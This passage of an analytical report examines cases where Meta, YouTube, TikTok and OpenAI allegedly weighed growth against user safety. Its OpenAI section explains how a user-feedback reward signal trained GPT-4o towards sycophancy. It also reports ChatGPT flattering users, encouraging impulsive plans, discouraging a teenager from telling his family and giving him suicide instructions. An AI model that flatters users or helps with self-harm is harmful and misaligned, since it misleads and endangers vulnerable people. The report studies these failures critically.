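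Unlike the account-privacy decision, the decision to bring back the filters has a named decision-maker, a clear recommendation from experts and a written objection from a colleague. Concern for growth was clearly part of the case for it, but the full motive is less certain. Growth was only one of the key considerations, and the districts do not quote the others. Meta also kept the filters out of the gallery, which was a partial safeguard. The evidence of harm came from expert judgment and correlational studies, and a chief executive could reasonably have found it inconclusive.

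### The 17-strike threshold and requests for staff

Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's head of safety and well-being from 2020 to 2023, testified that Meta would suspend an account only at its 17th violation for "prostitution and sexual solicitation." She called this "a very, very high strike threshold" by industry standards, and an internal document also refers to a "17x" policy (pp. 61–62 of the brief).

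The districts describe this as tolerance of sex trafficking. Some accounts that solicit prostitution belong to traffickers, but others belong to adults selling sex on their own behalf, so Jayakumar's words cover a wider group. Stone replied that Meta's current policy is to remove accounts as soon as anyone flags them for sex trafficking, Insurance Journal reports. In that reply, he did not deny the old threshold or say how many strikes Meta now allows for solicitation.

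The quoted passages also do not show that Meta set the threshold at 17 to protect growth. The document calls the area "severely under-resourced", which suggests a shortage of reviewers. Jayakumar met the same obstacle after learning in 2020 that Instagram had no specific option for reporting sexual images of children. She raised the problem several times, but colleagues told her that the option would take too much work to build and that Meta would then have to review the reports (pp. 60–61).

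Other requests for staff went to the top of the company. In 2017 Kevin Systrom, then Instagram's chief, asked Zuckerberg for safety engineers. Zuckerberg said he probably couldn't provide 13 engineers soon because Facebook had "more extreme issues" (p. 76). In 2019 an executive asked for 24 people to work on well-being, and Mosseri declined to pay for them from Instagram's budget. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, the head of global affairs, wrote to Zuckerberg that this work was "both under-staffed and fragmented". Zuckerberg did not reply. Clegg sent a smaller request in November, but no additional staff followed (pp. 76–77).

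In 2017 Zuckerberg was choosing between two safety problems, so his answer is not evidence that he put growth first. The later refusals suggest that well-being was a low priority, but the districts don't quote anyone who gave engagement as the reason. Meta usually replies that it has spent billions of dollars on safety, but a large total can hide a shortage in one team. In November 2020, Meta had about 30% of the capacity it needed to review child exploitation images (p. 73). An executive's testimony about that period indicates that the pandemic was partly to blame, yet Zuckerberg had told reporters in March that Meta was "surging" the number of people on such work.

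### Project Mercury

Late in 2019, Meta designed an experiment, codenamed Project Mercury, to find out how its products affect people. Researchers would ask randomly chosen users to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month while others carried on as normal. The survey company Nielsen would help compare the two groups using questionnaires, Meta's own records and data from participants' phones (pp. 26–27 of the brief).

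In a pilot for a Meta research project, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Because participants were assigned at random, the result could not simply reflect unhappy people using social media more. Meta ended the project after the pilot, saying internally that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased the participants' answers.

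In a fuller version of that explanation, quoted by Legal Reader, Stone said Meta had designed the study to overcome "expectation effects" and ended it because the pilot failed to do so. This is a serious scientific objection because participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may report feeling better simply because they expect to.

The objection justifies caution about the result but doesn't prove it false. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those who expected no benefit also improved. It could have given more weight to outcomes that are harder to imagine, such as phone use during the night. It could also have published the pilot with a warning. Clegg himself questioned whether media coverage could explain the whole effect, and a researcher insisted that the study "does show causal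 impact on social comparison" (p. 27), but neither remark shows how much of the improvement was real.

The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered "No". The Mercury pilot is weak support for the accusation because the quoted results are not specific to teenage girls. A 2019 study in which young people blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression is stronger support, but it recorded their beliefs, whereas the senators had asked about a correlation with use.

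Meta ended a study, which is different from refusing a safeguard, and the quoted messages show more concern about its reputation than about its growth. But the effect could be similar, because Meta stopped collecting the evidence that a safety team would need to argue that people benefit from spending less time on Facebook.

### Scam advertisements and the revenue guardrail

The conflict is easiest to measure in advertising, because both the violations and the cost of stopping them can be counted in dollars. Jeff Horwitz, by then at Reuters, obtained internal documents on scam advertisements and reported on them on 6 November 2025. The resulting series won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces it.

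Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said many of the advertisements were legitimate, but declined to give a corrected figure.

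Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, and bans it automatically only at 95% or above. Below that level, a suspected scammer pays more to win an advertising auction. If the estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers scored at 90% are frauds, and Meta keeps selling ads to all 100. The threshold protects the ten honest advertisers, but Meta's treatment of known offenders is harder to defend. A small advertiser could collect eight strikes for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500.

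According to a document from February 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue. Over the first half of that year, 0.15% came to about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. The limit counted revenue lost by blocking scams as well as revenue lost by blocking honest businesses in error, so it did more than protect honest businesses from mistakes.

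Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other plans partly support this. Executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a drop nearly 19 times as large as 0.15% of revenue. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Meta can recover some of the lost revenue by selling a blocked scam's ad space to another advertiser. But the manager's message shows that at least one person running enforcement treated the guardrail as a real constraint.

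Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Neither figure measures how many scams remained. Reports can fall because people stop bothering to report, and Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

The China case is stronger evidence, because Meta tried a tougher policy and then abandoned it. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. The team was then "asked to pause" after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to one document. Meta disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Horwitz and Tham could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said. Stone replied that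 the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Meta later said that its targets had produced "an overall reduction in scams on the platform", according to Carrier Management (2025). Scams could have fallen worldwide while rising again among Chinese advertisers, so that claim does not explain why Meta gave up a policy that was working.

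In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had generated $28 million from rule-breaking advertisements in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled most of the spending. Another said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the monthly total, and wanted to check first that colleagues working on advertising growth would not object. The team expected the advertisers to move to accounts that Meta had left open, and concluded that "it's likely the revenue will return". Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

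## How did competition for viewing time affect safety at TikTok, YouTube and Instagram Reels?

YouTube and Instagram can't show ads to someone who is watching TikTok. Insiders at these companies say that pursuing viewing time made their products less safe. The evidence is uneven, and YouTube began doing so years before TikTok existed.

### YouTube's billion hours a day

In 2012 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. Its managers had concluded that the longer people watched, the more ads it could run, according to *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (Bergen, 2019), a Bloomberg investigation based on conversations with more than 20 current and recent employees. Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, when YouTube was a third of the way there, and later called the goal a "North Star" for technical staff. YouTube reached it in October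 2016.

In *You know what's cool?* (2017), YouTube gave a different reason for favouring watch time, which was that time spent showed better than a view whether someone had enjoyed a video. A misleading title can get people to click on a video but not to keep watching it. YouTube later disclosed that views fell by 20% as soon as it first used watch time in its recommendations. So its managers could accept a large loss on one measure of engagement when they believed another mattered more.

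Watch time still does not show whether a viewer is satisfied, angry or watching compulsively. The engineers who built YouTube's recommendation system did not choose its goal. One of them, Paul Covington, told a conference in 2017, "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric."

Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google until 2016, was one of several employees who tried to limit the damage. He proposed a middle category for videos that came close to breaking the rules. YouTube would keep these videos up but stop recommending them. YouTube turned him down. Bergen doesn't say why, and the proposal had gone to the head of YouTube policy, so this isn't clearly a case of growth managers overruling safety staff.

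An episode in February 2018 looks more like an override. A video claiming that victims of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were "crisis actors" spread on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page's recommendations to vetted news sources, but management rejected the idea. Bergen's source did not know why but said YouTube was then intent on increasing the time people spent watching news. That July, YouTube began featuring established outlets in its news sections.

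A former employee said that fewer than 20 people worked in trust and safety at YouTube at the end of 2017. YouTube replied that the team had since grown "significantly", but gave no number. A spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else, and said that since 2017 its recommendations had used a "responsibility" metric that included viewers' answers to satisfaction surveys.

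Google's leaders did stop one plan to reward engagement. Project Bean would have paid YouTube creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, even if the videos carried no ads. Wojcicki's team designed it after some creators threatened, late in 2016, to leave for rival sites. She presented it in October 2017 to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who rejected it. Two people told Bergen that Pichai feared it would worsen "filter bubbles", in which a feed keeps giving people more of what they already believe. A third said it would have made payments too complicated.

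### What the 2019 change achieved

In January 2019 YouTube essentially adopted Zunger's proposal, announcing that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting fake cures or claiming that the earth is flat. People could still find these videos by searching, and a channel's subscribers might still get them as recommendations. Up to nine outside evaluators rated each sample video, and YouTube trained software on their ratings to assess the rest.

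By that autumn, Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with the start of the programme in January. It excludes viewing that began with a search, a subscription or a link from another site. If these recommendations had accounted for half of all borderline viewing, a 70% cut would have reduced the total by 35%, or by less if people found the same videos another way. YouTube did not release the underlying numbers, according to a Washington Post report in the South China Morning Post. Some of the fall may also reflect changing interests, because YouTube compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups.

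By March 2021, YouTube had extended the change to every country where it operates. Its goal is to keep views of recommended borderline videos below 0.5% of all views. If these videos also made up 0.5% of viewing time, people would watch five million hours of them a day, out of a billion hours in total.

YouTube now argues that it had little to gain from borderline videos, because it has seen no evidence that they are more engaging on average and many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. Its experiment with tabloid-style videos supports this argument, since demoting them eventually raised watch time. If YouTube is right, recommending borderline videos until 2019 made the platform less safe without helping it grow.

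But an average can hide a small group of heavy viewers. Flat-earth videos may attract few people and still keep some of them watching for hours. Around early 2018, one employee grouped "alt-right" videos as if they were a YouTube category and found that their engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. Many of these videos may not have counted as borderline, so the finding does not refute YouTube's claim, but it suggests why a manager in 2018 might have expected demoting borderline videos to reduce engagement.

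### Children on TikTok's livestreams

TikTok LIVE lets people broadcast video while viewers send them virtual gifts bought with real money, and TikTok keeps part of the payment. Utah sued over the feature in June 2024. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Unsealed Redaction Highlights* (2025) contains passages from the state's complaint that quote TikTok's staff. The quotations are evidence from inside TikTok, but the account that connects them is the state's allegation.

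In June 2021 a senior employee warned that TikTok had "very limited options to protect minors from live content". It could not restrict livestreams by age or put warning screens on them. The employee wrote that TikTok should consider blocking all 13- to 15-year-olds from watching livestreams until it had reliable filters. Utah alleges that TikTok never did so, but the state infers this from its own investigation and TikTok's public statements, and does not quote any document in which anyone refused.

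TikTok's rules at the time barred people under 16 from hosting livestreams and people under 18 from sending or receiving gifts, according to The Star's *TikTok’s live video feature ‘groomed’ minors, Utah AG claims* (2025). An internal investigation, Project Meramec, found that children were getting around the rules. In January 2022, 112,000 users whom TikTok categorized as 13 to 15 hosted livestreams, and adults sent them many direct messages.

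The way TikTok promoted livestreams made this worse. Staff wrote that the recommendation algorithm "prefers feeds with gifts" and therefore "incentivizes sexual content". If viewers pay a host to undress by sending gifts, the algorithm shows the stream to more people, some of whom send more gifts, so it can promote sexual content without anyone deciding that it should.

Staff heard the results at an internal "Safety Summit" in May 2022. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Court Denies TikTok’s Motion to Dismiss in the State’s Second Lawsuit* alleges that TikTok executives knew the company profited from the exploitation of children, but the unsealed passages do not name anyone who attended. That month TikTok also assessed how valuable its young hosts were before deciding whether to raise the minimum age for hosts from 16 to 18. It counted 384,833 hosts aged 16 or 17, who had streamed for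 more than seven million minutes.

Counting the people a rule would affect is a normal part of preparing it, and doesn't show that TikTok put their value first. The Star reports that TikTok has since tightened its rules. But an internal study in December 2023 found that minors were still more likely than adults to reach high-risk livestreams.

TikTok says Utah relied on misleading quotations and old documents taken out of context, Legal Reader reports. Judge Coral Sanchez refused to dismiss the case, so Utah can try to prove its claims, but the ruling does not establish them. Even if Utah succeeds, the quoted documents are mainly about income from gifts and contain little about competition with other apps.

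### The users TikTok left unprotected

Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that the company tried to improve its algorithm almost every week to gain market share. Over that time, he saw more borderline videos appearing after users had been browsing for a while. He said engineers saw each video only as an ID number and relied on the safety teams to remove harmful ones. His account appeared in a March 2026 BBC investigation, which MyJoyOnline republished. It does not show that the frequent changes caused the increase, but a safety team that tests its protections against one version of an algorithm may have to repeat those tests a week later.

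In 2021 TikTok developed a protection against filter bubbles, meant to stop its feed from showing people one harmful theme after another. It withheld the protection from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". TikTok's internal review of March 2023 remains under a court seal, but *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that it described the decision as "a delicate balance" between safety and being able to measure the effect on the number of daily users.

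The review concerned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York whom TikTok had randomly placed in the unprotected group in January 2022. He died by suicide the following month. TikTok's staff examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. They judged that 73% dealt with themes such as sadness but broke no rules, and that almost 10% broke the rules. The review cannot establish that the protection would have saved him. Besides leaving him unprotected, TikTok failed to remove the rule-breaking videos, which it should have removed for everyone.

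Companies routinely test safeguards by withholding them from some users, and TikTok gave this one to 90% of its American users. The Pixel Envy blog post *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* takes that split as a sign that TikTok already expected the change to succeed. The harder questions are why the unprotected group was so large and why it included children.

If 60% of users return each day, groups of 15 million are enough to detect a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in that share, using the sample-size formula given earlier. *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that TikTok's review recommended shrinking the unprotected group to below 1% of users, which would still have left out at least 1.8 million people. Groups of that size could detect a fall of about 0.15 points. Measuring a rare harm might justify a larger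 group, but the reason TikTok recorded was the effect on daily users and "core metrics".

Drecksler reports that TikTok described the test as routine and said it has since changed how it runs such tests. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that TikTok was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users".

The BBC also reported a case involving political pressure at TikTok. A member of the trust and safety team, whom the BBC calls Nick, showed reporters the company's internal dashboard. A complaint about someone comparing a politician to a chicken had a higher priority than one from a 16-year-old in Iraq about sexual images that purported to show her. Nick said that when staff asked to put young people first, managers told them to keep to the existing order. He believed TikTok wanted good relations with governments to avoid being regulated or banned.

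TikTok replied that dedicated teams handle child safety cases in parallel, so one team's ranking does not delay them. That could be true, and the BBC's examples do not show how quickly another team acted, but they do suggest that someone considered the case involving the chicken urgent.

### The launch of Instagram Reels

Meta launched Reels, Instagram's short-video feature, in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Matt Motyl, then a senior researcher at the company, told the BBC that Meta launched it without sufficient safeguards. He shared an internal study which found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on posts in the main Instagram feed. Hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement 7% more.

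These percentages do not measure how common the abuse was. If 4 in 1,000 comments on ordinary posts were bullying, the rate on Reels would be 7 in 1,000. Some of the gap may come from the format, since a video that reaches strangers is likely to attract ruder comments than a photo shared with friends. But ruder comments were a foreseeable risk of copying TikTok, and a reason to prepare before the launch.

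Motyl said safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to introduce a protection, and that those teams had an incentive to refuse because "toxic stuff gets more engagement". A former senior employee said Meta assigned 700 people to expand Reels while denying safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people for election work. Meta could plainly have afforded those 12 posts, but the refusals do not prove that it neglected safety, since it had tens of thousands of people working on it.

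A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, gave the most direct account of competition weakening a safeguard. His team had been reducing borderline content in users' feeds until a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting material that was legal and popular. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said. He said colleagues were looking for another 2% or 3% of revenue for the next quarter because Meta was losing to TikTok.

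Tim is anonymous, and he qualified his account with "sort of", so Meta may have had a reason that he did not hear. The BBC quotes no document recording the decision. Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims and said, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." That denial does not fully address Tim's claim that Meta had stopped limiting such content, because Meta could do that without deliberately amplifying it.

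### Does competition explain these decisions or only excuse them?

Tim's account best fits the explanation that competition weakened safety, because in it Meta limited borderline content until a rival began to win. YouTube's history fits that explanation poorly. It chose its engagement target in 2012, before TikTok existed, and it demoted borderline videos in 2019, while TikTok was growing, after two years of public criticism and an advertiser boycott. According to Ding, TikTok changed its algorithm almost weekly to gain more users, even though it was already taking them from the other companies. So a company's own growth targets can create the pressure that its managers attribute to rivals.

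In the earlier example of two rival apps, a company that keeps a safeguard loses business to one that drops it. An A/B test can show that a safeguard reduces viewing, but not whether the lost time goes to a rival. Suppose a safeguard cuts a teenager's time on Reels from 60 minutes a day to 50. Meta loses the same ten minutes whether she spends eight of them on TikTok or goes to sleep, but a competitor gains only in the first case. Meta could find out where the time goes by asking some users to let it record their time on other apps. The insiders mention no such measurement in their accounts.

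A company that would protect its users if its rivals did the same should welcome a law that binds them all, so its attitude to such laws is another clue to whether competition is holding it back. Opposition to a particular law would not settle the matter, because the company might sincerely object to the law's effect on speech.

Internal test results would reveal more. If a company's own tests showed that a safeguard would not drive users away and the company still rejected it, competition cannot have been the reason. In August 2026, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for the full results of its filter-bubble experiment. In the same letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), they asked whether TikTok had ever declined or significantly changed a safety feature after finding that it could affect engagement.

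## Why did OpenAI release a ChatGPT update that its own testers doubted?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published a post-mortem admitting that some of its own testers had felt uneasy before the launch. Most evidence of overrides at Meta and TikTok comes from lawsuits and leaks, but OpenAI conceded the central facts itself within a week.

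### How a chatbot learns to please

OpenAI first trains a model on a vast amount of text, which teaches it to continue a passage but not to behave like an assistant. OpenAI then trains it to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. One signal may reward correct answers, another safe answers, and another answers that users like, and OpenAI chooses how much each counts.

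The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs-up signal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
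| Total if thumbs-up counts for 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Total if thumbs-up counts for 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The honest answer scores higher until the thumbs-up signal makes up about 43% of the total. Above that share, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal still gives honesty the higher score. The total is a weighted sum, like the score that ranks posts in a feed. But ranking a feed only selects from posts that people have already written, whereas training changes what the chatbot writes, including for people who never rate an answer.

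OpenAI had reason to value users' approval. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had trained GPT-4o on people's choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT offered them millions of times a day. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, posted by ziyunli, quotes the Journal as saying that early versions trained heavily this way were not appreciably better at science or reasoning. Even so, people used the model much more. Mint's version of the story, under the same title, reports that someone who worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept relying on these user signals for later updates, although some staff had warned earlier that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

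### Choosing HH

The fullest outside account of the April launch is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version that staff came to call HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

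Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no required pre-release test for it. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, so the vibe check was only advisory. OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' "subjective flags", as it called them, justified holding back a model with good test results. It launched HH because the people who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

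The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem. People tend to enjoy a compliment when they receive it, and any harm may come weeks later. Severe harm is also rare. When OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations later that year, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a one-fifth rise in that rate takes about 570,000 people in each group, but OpenAI says it tests updates on a small number of users. Even a larger test would not have helped, because the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

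Many users noticed the flattery immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. That version, released in late March and known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

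HH was public for only a few days, but OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but they make keeping GG look at least as serious a decision as launching HH. OpenAI reportedly kept GG for its abilities, not its effect on engagement.

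### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and three of its employees disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery internally but reported only that the model felt wrong. OpenAI acknowledges discussing the risk of sycophancy "for a while". If the people who approved the launch had seen the Slack channel, they would have had a specific fault to consider instead of vague unease.

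The post-mortem also does not mention that HH brought users back more often, though it says they "liked" the model and lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure. The omission matters because the return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the problem arose because OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. The post-mortem blames several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data. One of OpenAI's model designers instead blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI is also inconsistent about when it began using the thumbs-up data. The post-mortem presents that reward signal as new, while the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such feedback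 as a normal part of shaping its models.

The launch was an override in that OpenAI went ahead despite a warning. It is a less clear case than Meta's refusal to make teenagers' accounts private, because the Model Behavior team handled tone and neither account of the launch says that the team formally asked for a delay. Unlike Meta's documents, neither account quotes a message that gives growth as the reason. A manager who sees that people prefer a model and return to it could sincerely conclude that it is better. But people may also prefer a chatbot and return to it because it flatters them, so a company may choose growth over safety without noticing.

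### The study of heavy users

OpenAI already had some evidence that users returning often was not always a good sign. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. They had expected a new voice mode that sighed and paused for breath to cause trouble, but it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations had more emotional content, and some included pet names for the chatbot.

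The researchers published these findings in March 2025, a month before HH. The study led to the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI set the idea aside for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

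The colleagues were right that the link with heavy use does not prove that ChatGPT harmed anyone, since lonely or distressed people may talk to it more because they already feel bad. But a break prompt is easy to build and test. OpenAI could have shown it to half of its heaviest users and asked both halves how they felt a month later, which would have produced better evidence than the study that critics found weak.

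Nobody seems to have refused the break prompt outright. The researchers expected resistance and held back, so there may be no written rejection for a lawyer to find later. By August 2025, ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during very long sessions.

### GPT-5 and "Code Orange"

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model that month. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Outside testers agreed that it was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT team found that it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to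 chatbots.

Some users called GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. He also promised to allow erotic conversations for adults, but OpenAI later abandoned that plan.

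It is uncertain how much the safer model reduced ChatGPT use. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that Altman told staff early in 2026 that ChatGPT was "once again" growing by more than 10% a month, which suggests that growth had slowed. But Google was competing hard for the same users, and in their messages neither Altman nor Turley distinguished people who disliked GPT-5's manner from people who preferred a rival for other reasons.

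OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company tracks how many people come back, since it takes their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In August 2025 OpenAI had said that it did not aim to hold people's attention and cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. The distinction is reasonable because the 5% goal counted daily users, not the time they spent, so OpenAI could meet it by making the chatbot more useful.

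But HH is a counterexample to Wong's argument. More people returned to it because it flattered them, so the higher return rate did not show that the model was more useful. To tell healthy engagement from unhealthy, OpenAI would also need to know whether the people who return most are better off for it, the question the MIT study raised.

Later in 2025 Altman called for more training on users' one-click feedback, the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to Mint, Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now gain from the extra engagement. OpenAI had promised better tests in its post-mortem but had not promised to give up user feedback, so the additional training would not break its promises, though it made those tests more important.

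OpenAI has also acted against some users' wishes by retiring GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) reports that these users complained about newer guardrails that discouraged the relationships they had formed with the old model. Because these devoted users were so few, retiring the model is only modest evidence that OpenAI will give up engagement for safety.

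### What the lawsuits allege about ChatGPT's suicide rules

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, accuse the company of loosening its rules on suicide to keep people talking to ChatGPT. Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update played no part in his death, but GG was already in use.

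TIME reports that OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, shortly before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that instruction with one saying the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", while still forbidding it to encourage self-harm. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed in San Francisco by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, adds that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. The new rules required the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

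The lawyers allege that OpenAI made both changes for engagement. In the passage that makes this charge, they quote the instructions but no employee explaining them. They also say that Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. That fits their claim, but his use could also have risen because his condition was getting worse.

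OpenAI could have had a good reason to drop the refusal, since a suicidal person who reads "I can't answer that" may close the app and talk to nobody. The company says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy, so ChatGPT may have moved away from bare refusals more than a year before the written rule changed. Crisis counsellors stay in conversations about suicide every day without enabling it, although the complaint calls those two aims contradictory.

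The stronger objection is that a rule against quitting keeps a vulnerable person in long conversations, where the other safeguards are least reliable. OpenAI itself admitted in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows longer. According to the Times, ChatGPT periodically suggested that Raine call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him instructions for suicide.

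OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but denied responsibility. PolitiFact reports that the company said he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI did not explain in this reply why the rules changed.

### What OpenAI has changed since

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Those commitments would give the testers' vibe check something close to the power to stop a release. The best evidence that this works would be OpenAI holding back a model that users liked because its testers advised against releasing it.

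OpenAI has also worked on the weakness in long conversations. In May 2026 it introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of danger from one chat to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the latest updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company did not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so the safeguard seems to have done little to reduce ChatGPT's appeal.

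ChatGPT for Teens followed in August 2026, with tighter limits on content about self-harm and eating disorders. It is also not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that by releasing it, OpenAI admitted it could make the adult version safer and chooses not to. That is too sweeping, since a novelist or a nurse may have good reason to ask about violence or overdoses. But adults would seem to lose little if the chatbot stopped professing affection.

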